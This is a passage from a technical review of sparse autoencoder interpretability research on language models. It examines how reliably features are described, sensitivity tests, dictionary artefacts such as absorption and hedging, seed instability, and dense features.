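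Comparing the default score thresholds with the reference set gives a rough idea of how often scorers reject good descriptions. The thresholds recovered 84 percent of the features that the reference set counts as well explained, so at most 16 percent of those features failed because of their scores. In this dictionary, accepting bad descriptions was a far more common mistake. The thresholds passed 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10 percent as noisy, while the experts identified 67 to 87 percent.

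The share of failures caused by the explainers is less certain. Missed patterns made up 19 to 31 percent of the stage 3 failures that the experts labelled by hand, and 10 to 16 percent after the classifier spread the labels. Neither range comes from a random sample, so the exact percentages are unreliable and the true share could be outside both. Noisy features are probably still more common than missed patterns, since they outnumber them by more than two to one in every expert's hand labels and by more than five to one in the totals.

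### What the judges meant by noisy

The experts labeled a feature "noisy" when they looked at 20 passages and found no coherent pattern. This would happen if the feature activated at random, but also if it represented a concept that no human has, so the label doesn't establish that the feature itself is noisy.

Kim and colleagues note that a feature with several separate patterns, or one that matters mainly for its effect on the output, might deserve its own category. The judges also disagreed about how strict to be. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.48 and 0.66, and they differed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or noisy. If most of a feature's passages fit "careful examination of records", one reader may accept that description despite the exceptions while another considers the feature noisy.

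Judges can also overlook an ordinary pattern. For feature 10361, the explainers agreed on the word "missing". The second expert read this first, found few matches in the passages, and marked the descriptions as inadequate. In stage 3, the expert looked more closely, noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and changed the label to well explained. The same expert reversed two more decisions like this. Feature 10361 never received the noisy label, but it came within one stage of being a candidate, though its concept is familiar to any English speaker.

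Kim and colleagues, however, attribute the three reversals to anchoring, because this expert read the explainers' phrases before the passages, and the two experts who formed their own view first made no such reversals. Someone who looks for absence in 20 varied passages may well find it, whether or not absence is what activates the feature. Running the model on new texts written with and without the idea of something missing would settle this. One of the experts asked for this option, but the program didn't have it.

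What readers know also affects which patterns they can see. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries of about a million features for Qwen3-30B-A3B and had GPT-5.5 describe a sample of them. One feature is active only on the symbol "<=" when it appears in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 described it as "Binary search loop condition", a human concept that many people don't know. A judge who doesn't program would see "<=" in some code and no reason why the feature ignores the same symbol elsewhere.

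### Testing a feature without describing it

New texts can help distinguish a feature that tracks an unfamiliar concept from one that is noise. If the feature follows some regularity, a system that learns the regularity from examples should be able to write new texts that activate the feature, even if nobody can name what the texts have in common. If the feature's activity is random, the new texts should fail to activate it.

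Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test along these lines, although they had a different purpose. They wanted to know how reliably a feature activates on texts that resemble its known examples, which they call its sensitivity. The procedure is short:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest, and cut each to ten tokens on either side of the active token.
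2. Give them to GPT-4.1-mini, without any description, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the model on the new texts. The sensitivity is the share that activates the feature.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues included the feature's description in the prompt, and the new texts activated the feature less often than when they left it out. They attributed this to descriptions that were too general. For these features, then, the passages contain information that GPT-4.1-mini can use but the explainer left out of its description.

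The main experiment used a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Sensitivity and description score had a correlation of only 0.24, so the two often differ, and a feature can be high on either one and low on the other.

Some features have a good description but low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues call this "many", though 82 is about 6 percent. To rule out bad texts as the cause, they had annotators blindly compare 62 of the failed texts with real activating passages. The annotators rated 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 percent of the real passages, so the low sensitivity was not due to bad texts.

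Kantamneni and colleagues studied a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". On English sentences, it detects the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature isn't active at all on the French phrase itself. The description is correct but too broad, and adding "in English" would fix much of the problem. Other gaps between a description and what the feature responds to are arbitrary and have no such simple correction.

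The opposite combination, high sensitivity with a low description score, matters more here. Such a feature follows a pattern that a language model can continue but that the explainer and scorer together failed to capture. If alien concepts are common, they should appear in this group. Tian and colleagues examined features like this and concluded that most are readable and that the low scores mainly reflect noise in the automatic scoring. They print eight, drawn at random from those with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and a description score of 0.6 or less.

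This counts against the alien reading, but only mildly. The judgement about these features is the researchers' own, made without blinding, since the annotators in the blind test saw only features with high description scores. It also doesn't separate the explainer's mistakes from the scorer's. And a dense feature can pass the test without having any pattern, because it is active on a large share of whatever GPT-4.1-mini writes. (Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and how often a feature is active, at −0.06, so this can't explain most of the high results.)

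The larger problem is how Tian and colleagues selected features. They excluded rare ones, along with any that stayed active on fewer than 90 percent of their own shortened passages. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled for the main experiment. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries they tested, the filter removed 51 percent of features at a dictionary size of 65,000 and 79 percent at a million. The removed features probably include those most likely to puzzle a reader.

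The exclusions suggest that many features depend on text more than ten tokens back, although some weak activations may also vanish after any small change of context. Explainers often work from short excerpts too, and a judge who has only those excerpts will call a feature noisy if the cause of its activation lies outside them.

Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues still found the decline after correcting for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested. Making a dictionary larger therefore doesn't simply turn vague features into precise ones.

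### How much better describers help

If explainers miss patterns, better explainers should find some of them. Researchers have tried several improvements. The published gains are real, but they are mostly for units that already had some chance of being described well.

One approach is to give a unit more than one description. The PRISM method (*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, 2025) collects 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activity, sorts them by similarity into five clusters, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each cluster. To score a description, the researchers generate texts that match it and measure how well the unit's activity separates them from ordinary texts, again as an AUROC.

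On neurons in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's original single descriptions scored 0.64 and the best of PRISM's five scored 0.85. Part of that gain comes from having five attempts. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65. The average PRISM description also scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single descriptions. It is fairer to compare each score with chance. The best of PRISM's five is 0.20 above its chance level of 0.65, and OpenAI's single description is about 0.14 above a chance level of 0.5, so PRISM does improve on OpenAI's method, but by much less than the jump from 0.64 to 0.85 suggests.

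On SAE features, PRISM scored no higher than the method it was compared with, an ensemble by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that uses a feature's effect on the model's output. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small features. On Gemma Scope features, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.54 and the ensemble's scored 0.58, but the uncertainty ranges of both scores include 0.5. One reason may be that SAE features have fewer separate patterns to find. PRISM's five descriptions of a Gemma Scope feature were more alike than those of any other kind of unit in the study.

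The scoring may also penalize sparse features. The printed AUROC formula counts only pairs in which the matching text activates the feature more than the ordinary text does, so ties earn nothing. A feature that is active on 20 percent of the matching texts and none of the ordinary ones would score 0.2, but it would score 0.6 under the usual convention of counting each tie as half a point. If the researchers' code followed the printed formula, the low scores for SAE features are weak evidence about the quality of the descriptions.

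Other descriptions are based on a feature's effect on the model's output. Zhuo and colleagues multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to produce its next-token predictions. This gives the ten tokens that the feature makes most likely and the ten that it suppresses most. They give the explainer, GPT-5.5, these lists and ten passages, five of those that activate the feature most strongly and five random ones. They added the random passages because the strongest ones were often near-copies of one another, which led the explainer to describe their literal wording.

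GPT-5.5 can also answer "Uninterpretable", so it doesn't have to invent a description when the evidence is incoherent. The share of features that get this answer would be a useful estimate of how many a strong recent explainer can't describe, but Zhuo and colleagues don't report it. They also don't publish description scores for the method.

*SAGE* (2025) turns description into a series of experiments. A language model proposes several descriptions from the passages where the feature is most active, and a second model writes texts to test them. The system runs the target model on these texts, a third model reads off the feature's activity, and a fourth accepts, rejects or refines each description. The loop continues until a description is accepted. This should help with descriptions that are too broad. For the "stop" neuron, for example, a test text about a bus stop would expose the mistake.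 It should also help with cases like feature 10361, where it was unclear whether the idea of absence drives the activity. But the loop can only test ideas that a language model proposes, and as Kim and colleagues point out, a language model still makes the final decision.

The most radical change is to dispense with the passages. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the feature's direction to a model's own activations and train the model to state what it means. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and at one layer the researchers change the activations of its last four tokens:

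```
h′ = h + α · n · v / ‖v‖
```

Here h is the original activation, v is the feature's direction, n is the average length of the activations at those four tokens, and α sets the strength and is normally 0.2. Training leaves the layers up to that point fixed and updates the later ones using pairs of features and existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features.

Success is measured by how often another language model judges that the new description agrees with the existing one. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreement was 1.6 percent before training, 36.4 percent after 1,500 examples and 52.3 percent after 48,000. It was 64.4 percent on a second dictionary for the same layer that was not used in training. The judging was lenient, since a description that was broader or narrower than the existing one still counted as agreeing.

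| Method | Tested on | Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | AUROC | 0.64 (single description) | 0.85 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | GPT-2 Small features | AUROC | 0.57 (output-based) | 0.57 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | Gemma Scope features | AUROC | 0.58 (output-based) | 0.54 |
| SAEVerbalizer | Gemma 3 27B features with good descriptions | Agreement with existing description | 1.6% (before training) | 52.3% |

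The SAEVerbalizer figures are very weak evidence about undescribed features, because for both training and testing, Meng and colleagues kept only features whose passages had a consistent pattern and whose existing description fitted it. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recover a description from a direction alone, but not whether it can find one where other explainers failed. A model trained only on features with clear meanings has also had no practice in declining to answer.

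A few selected cases suggest that the trained model can improve on existing descriptions. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token with the highest activity is always "forever", which was also the trained model's answer. That answer is more exact, though the existing description was already tolerable.

Meng and colleagues filtered so strictly because of an earlier inspection. They took 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B and read the passages that activated each one most strongly. They found no sufficiently coherent pattern for 155 of the features (77.5 percent). Of the other 45 features, 23 had an accurate description and 22 had an inaccurate one.

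This allows a rough estimate of what better explainers could achieve. If they corrected all 22 inaccurate descriptions, the share of features with an accurate description would rise from 11.5 to 22.5 percent, leaving 77.5 percent without one. In the DECODE totals, correcting every description that missed a pattern would raise the well-explained share from 45–51 percent to 53–56 percent.

The gap between the two studies is too large to be due to chance, because with 200 features the sampling error is only about six percentage points either way. Meng and colleagues used a different model and a dictionary 16 times as large as Kim and colleagues'. They read only the passages that activated each feature most strongly, while Kim and colleagues sampled the whole range of activity. One team may also have had a stricter idea of coherence. In both studies, though, the explainers' mistakes account for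 a minority of the failures, and most of the rest are features in which people found nothing to describe.

Better methods could exceed these estimates, because both depend on what people could see in the passages they had. Longer excerpts, purpose-written test texts and the features' effects on model output might reveal ordinary patterns in features where judges found none. The PRISM and SAEVerbalizer scores don't measure how often this would happen, because neither experiment tested such features separately.

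## When the feature is an artefact of the dictionary

If people read a feature's passages and find nothing to describe, the feature may be an artefact, a dictionary entry that comes from how researchers train SAEs and matches nothing the model computes with. Some artefacts look like noise, some look like odd concepts that nobody has a word for, and some look entirely ordinary.

Researchers have no list of a language model's underlying features, so they can't look up which dictionary entries are artefacts. But they can work out which mistakes the training loss rewards, plant known features in artificial data, randomise parts of a dictionary or a model, and train the same dictionary repeatedly to see what changes.

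### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "math", which may split into features such as "algebra" and "geometry". Sparsity encourages splitting because one feature that combines general mathematics with what is specific to algebra can replace two active features. Splitting is often harmless. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, tokens starting with "L" have two features, one for the capital and one for the small letter, and both are easy to describe in English.

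Absorption is more misleading. In their DECODE study, Kim and colleagues describe a feature that is active on words starting with "sta", except for "state", which has its own feature. English has no name for this category, and it is hard to see what use a model would have for it. But two ordinary underlying features and a sparsity penalty are enough to produce the feature.

Suppose the model has a direction s for words starting with "sta" and a direction t for the word "state", at right angles to each other and both of length 1. Leaving aside everything else about the words, the activation is s on "stable" and s + t on "state". Two different dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly:

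| Dictionary | Directions | Total activity on "stable" | Total activity on "state" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | s and t | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorbing | s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

The penalty is λ times the total activity, so the absorbing dictionary lowers it by 0.59λ on every "state" and is no worse elsewhere. Its "sta" feature has to stay inactive on "state". The encoder can do this with the weights s − t, which give 1 on "stable" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "state". A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption still frees one of its k places for something else. The training loss therefore produces the exception for "state", even if the model treats "state" like any other "sta" word.

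The description "words starting with 'sta'" would now wrongly predict that the feature activates on every "state", a common word. Adding an exception for "state" would raise the score, but the description would present a quirk of the SAE as a concept in the model.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a real dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 identifies tokens starting with "S" fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but is inactive on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. They had the model name the first letter of "short" and switched off features one at a time. Switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. They had separately used labelled words to find a "starts with S" direction. When they removed the part of feature 1085 along that direction, switching off the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was using first-letter information that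 the dictionary had stored in the feature for "short".

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. All the evidence from language models comes from spelling, where the right answers are known, so it is unclear how common absorption is for other concepts. Kim and colleagues' experts found only 18 to 57 features that divided a concept arbitrarily, but they compared only pairs of features with similar directions. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so Kim and colleagues' method would probably have missed it.

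Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few entries, and the reconstruction part of the loss causes it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies a case in which one entry has to represent two underlying features. In one version, the activation is s on 30 percent of tokens and s + t on another 10 percent. An entry that points along s makes no error on the first group and a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10 over all tokens. Tilting it 17 degrees towards t raises the error on the first group to 0.08 but cuts it to 0.45 on the second, and the average falls to 0.07. Training therefore produces a mixture that matches neither underlying feature. A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the tilted entry is active on the same tokens as the untilted one.

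To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to existing dictionaries and continued training. If the old entries had contained parts of the features that the new ones represented, the old entries' directions should shift accordingly. The directions shifted this way at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536, and by far the most at 4,096 and below.

| Distortion | What happens | Gets worse with |
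|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One feature becomes several narrower ones | Larger or sparser dictionaries |
| Absorption | A general feature is inactive where a specific one is active | Larger or sparser dictionaries |
| Hedging | A feature contains part of another that has no entry of its own | Smaller dictionaries |

Changing the dictionary size therefore replaces one problem with another, and the number of features active at once also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs mix correlated features when this number is too low or too high, and that it is too low in most commonly used SAEs. Gao and colleagues had found that simple word patterns predict features better when fewer are active, so the setting that makes features easiest to describe may also mix them.

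### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many true features an SAE finds in artificial activations built from known directions, as in Chanin's synthetic test. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on these activations and gave each the correct dictionary size (3,200) and number of active features (20). Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they used BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a batch of activations as a whole, and Matryoshka, which also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own.

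In the simpler experiment, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry.

In the more realistic experiment, some features were thousands of times as common as others. Each of the four types explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, and the other three each recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

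The feature frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used help explain how an SAE can recover only 7 to 9 percent of the features yet explain 71 percent of the variance. By their formula, the most common 7 percent of features account for half of all activity, and the most common 9 percent account for 59 percent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. But its dictionary still has 3,200 entries, and unless many are duplicates, roughly nine in ten match none of the features used to generate the data. Those entries are artefacts, even though they help with the reconstruction.

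By the same formula, if the 43 percent of features that TopK recovered were strictly the most frequent ones, those it missed would supply only about 1 percent of the activity. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

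These percentages don't carry over to language models, whose features are presumably not random directions that switch on independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations between features would only make the task harder. The experiment does show that a dictionary can have the right size, the right sparsity and respectable reconstruction, yet consist mostly of artefacts.

### Dictionaries with random parts

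On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept its random feature directions fixed (a frozen decoder). The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (a soft-frozen decoder). The third kept its random encoder weights fixed, so training could change only each feature's threshold and direction (a frozen encoder).

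The main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini described 200 features from each dictionary and predicted their activity on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary scored 0.87 (0.88 in one part of the paper), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. One of the describable features in the soft-frozen dictionary was for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

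The researchers also measured how well the single best feature predicts a labelled property of a text, such as its sentiment (probing). They then tested whether changing the features can edit one fact about a subject without affecting others (editing).

| BatchTopK dictionary | Fraction of variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
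| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the partly random dictionaries "match" the trained ones is stronger than their statistics support. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for probing, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen dictionary can also learn a lot despite its random start. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an underlying feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would take substantial learning. More importantly, the encoder was free to learn, and Chanin had already shown with a shuffled decoder that the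 description score doesn't depend on the decoder's directions.

The frozen encoder is the better test of whether random activity can get a good description, and its results were much weaker. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, which is still a lot for features whose activity comes from random weights and a learned threshold. The comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 mainly shows that a good description is weak evidence that the feature's direction is right. It doesn't show that descriptions work equally well for random patterns of activity.

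TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK did well earlier only because the synthetic data were so simple. They may be right, but the comparison can't show it because none of these tests measures how many true features an SAE recovers. The paper's main argument is that the tests are poor substitutes for measuring this directly. TopK could be finding more of the model's features without scoring higher.

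### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE.

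In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell nearly to chance.

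The control suggests why a random model can have describable features. Each time "state" appears, the same vector enters the model, and random weights turn similar inputs into similar outputs. The activations for "state" therefore form a cluster. An SAE can give that cluster a dictionary entry, which an explainer can correctly describe as the word "state". The pattern is real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

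Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, so most features probably responded to only one or a few words.

The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised version concludes more cautiously that common SAE metrics are "useful but insufficient proxies" for understanding what a model computes. It explicitly doesn't claim that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models. A dictionary can have a high average score whether it is full of learned concepts or single words, so researchers should report a random model's scores alongside the trained model's.

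### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE's weights start as random numbers set by a seed. If SAEs simply uncovered a fixed list of underlying features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the two dictionaries' features to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner.

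The dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features each, shared 42 percent of their features. Those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30 percent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features, so adding features didn't bring the dictionaries closer to a common list.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features had good ones too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary was active on short fragments inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary might never have learned of the first feature.

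Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each for GPT-2. About 52 percent of features were stable, appearing in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, appearing in 5 percent or fewer. These results look better than those for Pythia and Llama partly because the criterion was easier to meet, since only the decoder directions had to match and several features could match the same one.

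Unstable features got lower description scores, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features. Among features that scored above 0.7, descriptions of unstable features contained the word "substring" more often (39 percent, compared with 11 percent for stable features) and "phrase" less often (4 percent, compared with 32 percent). For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone 88 percent of the time.

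But low scores are an unreliable sign of instability. The paper's counts imply that roughly 64 percent of unstable features scored above 0.7, compared with about 77 percent of stable ones. (That is an easy threshold. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe the test, 12 of its 14 passages were chosen for the feature's activity, so a scorer that always answered yes would get 0.86.)

Unstable features aren't necessarily noise, either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of these features lie mostly in a limited subspace of the activation space, and that this subspace is much the same for every seed. Dictionaries trained with different seeds can describe the same subspace with different directions, just as two people can describe positions on the same table with axes drawn at different angles, neither choice being more correct.

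A test of this explanation used artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence for GPT-2 is less clear. The subspace of the unstable features has an effective size of about 60 percent of all the dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably by chance. A simple classifier provides better evidence. It was trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary and worked nearly as well on dictionaries from other seeds, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

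If this explanation is right for many of these features, describing them one at a time is the wrong task. Such a feature could activate on a confusing mix of passages because its direction is an arbitrary mixture of directions in a subspace, even though the subspace as a whole carries information that the model represents. It would then be a mistake to treat the mix of passages as a concept, or to dismiss everything behind it as random.

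Stability detects something that description scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, stable features almost disappeared, although some descriptions still scored highly. But stability doesn't prove that a feature is genuine. The absorbing dictionary in the "sta" example has a lower loss than the faithful one, so SAEs trained with different seeds could all learn the same gap at "state".

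The way the SAE enforces sparsity also affects stability. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3 to 0.6 percent), but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. TopK and BatchTopK were almost identical in stability and reconstruction, even though they were at opposite extremes in the simpler synthetic test. This is some independent support for the suspicion that TopK's success in that test was specific to artificial data.

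The amount of training data has an even larger effect on whether a particular feature appears. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. For one Gemma 2 2B configuration, only 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens. Description scores did not consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. Two dictionaries can therefore have similar description scores but almost no features in common.

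Ghosh and colleagues also set out conditions under which more data would make two dictionaries agree. The SAEs must have the same training objective, enough data to estimate it accurately, and training that finds the best solution. That solution must also be unique, apart from the order of the features. Arbitrary axes within a subspace would violate this last condition, however much data there was. Even if all the conditions held, the dictionaries would agree only on the solution with the lowest loss, which could include absorption.

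### What a description score can rule out

A badly described feature may therefore be a hedged mixture, an arbitrary direction in a subspace, or a general feature with a gap, rather than a unit of the model. None of these requires a concept unknown to humans. The share of failures that these cases explain is uncertain. Only about 10 percent of the GPT-2 features were unstable, while Kim and colleagues' experts called 43 to 46 percent of their Gemma features noisy. The models and methods differ, but this strict kind of instability probably doesn't account for all the noisy features.

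A well-described feature may also not be a unit the model computes with. For example, a model might represent colours by the amounts of red, green and blue, and compute only with those three quantities. An SAE trained on texts about many colours could still form separate entries for turquoise and maroon, since each is rare and produces its own cluster of activations. Both entries would get excellent descriptions, but the model would not be computing with either. So features with good descriptions are also weak evidence that a model computes with human concepts.

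Researchers usually defend description scores by saying that good scores are necessary, even if they aren't sufficient. Korznikov and colleagues allow that passing the standard tests may be necessary, and present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. Some failures do get low scores, including the frozen encoder and the control in which words had no consistent representation. A researcher who finds low scores throughout a dictionary has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with it.

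Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue more explicitly from the purpose of a dictionary, which they take to be providing units in which people can understand a model's behaviour. They derive five requirements: each feature should stand for one concept, no two features should duplicate each other, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, no feature should be dead, and few should be active at once. A description that predicts a feature's activity on new texts is evidence that the feature meets the first requirement. They consider all five necessary, but not sufficient to show that the model uses the features.

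They also argue that an average over all features gives too little weight to the important ones. In the hundreds of SAEs they tested, the features that contributed the most activity were systematically harder to describe and more often duplicates. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the activity on a token, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. A dictionary can therefore have a good average score even if its most heavily used features have poor descriptions.

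Whether a feature needs a good description depends on what the dictionary is for. It clearly does if the aim is to give people units they can understand, because a feature nobody can describe fails that purpose even if the model depends on it. If the aim is to find the units the model computes with, a good description is necessary only if all those units correspond to human concepts. Anyone asking whether models have alien concepts can't assume that. A low description score is then a reason to test the feature further, for instance by checking whether it reappears in dictionaries trained with other seeds, but it doesn't settle whether the feature is an artefact.

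## Features described by their function

A description of a feature's effect on the model can be quite different from a description of the texts that activate it. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a feature in the final layer of Gemma 2 2B that is active on 16 percent of all tokens. Reading those tokens is unlikely to reveal what they have in common, because the feature's direction mainly changes the probability that the next token starts with R.

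In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the model's weights to predict which features would affect attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. They then switched off each of these features on the text that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they switched off another feature that was active on the same token and had a direction of the same length.

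When Liu and Deng switched features off, those predicted to control where a token's attention goes had a larger effect than the comparison feature in 93 to 100 percent of cases. For features predicted to attract attention from later tokens, the figure was 88 to 98 percent. In the two Gemma 2 models, features that didn't promote a coherent group of words played a larger part in attention than other features in most layers. A feature can therefore direct the flow of information between tokens even if it looks meaningless when judged by the words it promotes. Liu and Deng chose the features by their predicted effects, so the experiment doesn't show how many badly described features work this way.

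Dense features, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens, are a good test of descriptions by function because ordinary descriptions do badly on them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) found in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* that description scores fell as features became more frequent. They also found that the usual JumpReLU penalty does little to prevent dense features, because it depends only on the average number of features active per token. The penalty is the same for a hundred features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens as for one that is always active and 99 that never are. When they added a term that grows with the square of a feature's frequency, most dense features disappeared and reconstruction became only slightly worse.

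One reader objected that dense features might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer features could raise the description scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents. One of the researchers replied that this was plausible and that they weren't presenting the new penalty as a better method.

### Removing the dense subspace

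Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training produces dense features regardless of the data. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from the final layer of Gemma 2 2B (layer 25), using a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of features that weren't dense.

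The new SAE had almost no dense features, while the control still had many. This happened with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't get rid of dense features either, as their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

The result is good evidence that dense features come from a particular part of the activations. If they were simply a by-product of training, the new SAE should have formed some from whatever remained. The result doesn't show that each dense feature is a unit the model uses, because an SAE could divide that part of the activations along the wrong axes. An earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), suggests that this happens, since the dense subspace stayed much the same across training seeds but the individual dense features changed.

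The experiment with the new penalty is compatible with this, because an SAE penalized for dense features can spread the same information over many rarer ones. The dense features can then disappear while the information remains.

### Opposed pairs

Most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues compared each feature with every other feature in the dictionary. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and they kept each feature's highest product as its score. A score near 1 means that the two features are either nearly opposite or nearly identical, and they checked for near-identical pairs and found none. Most features active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

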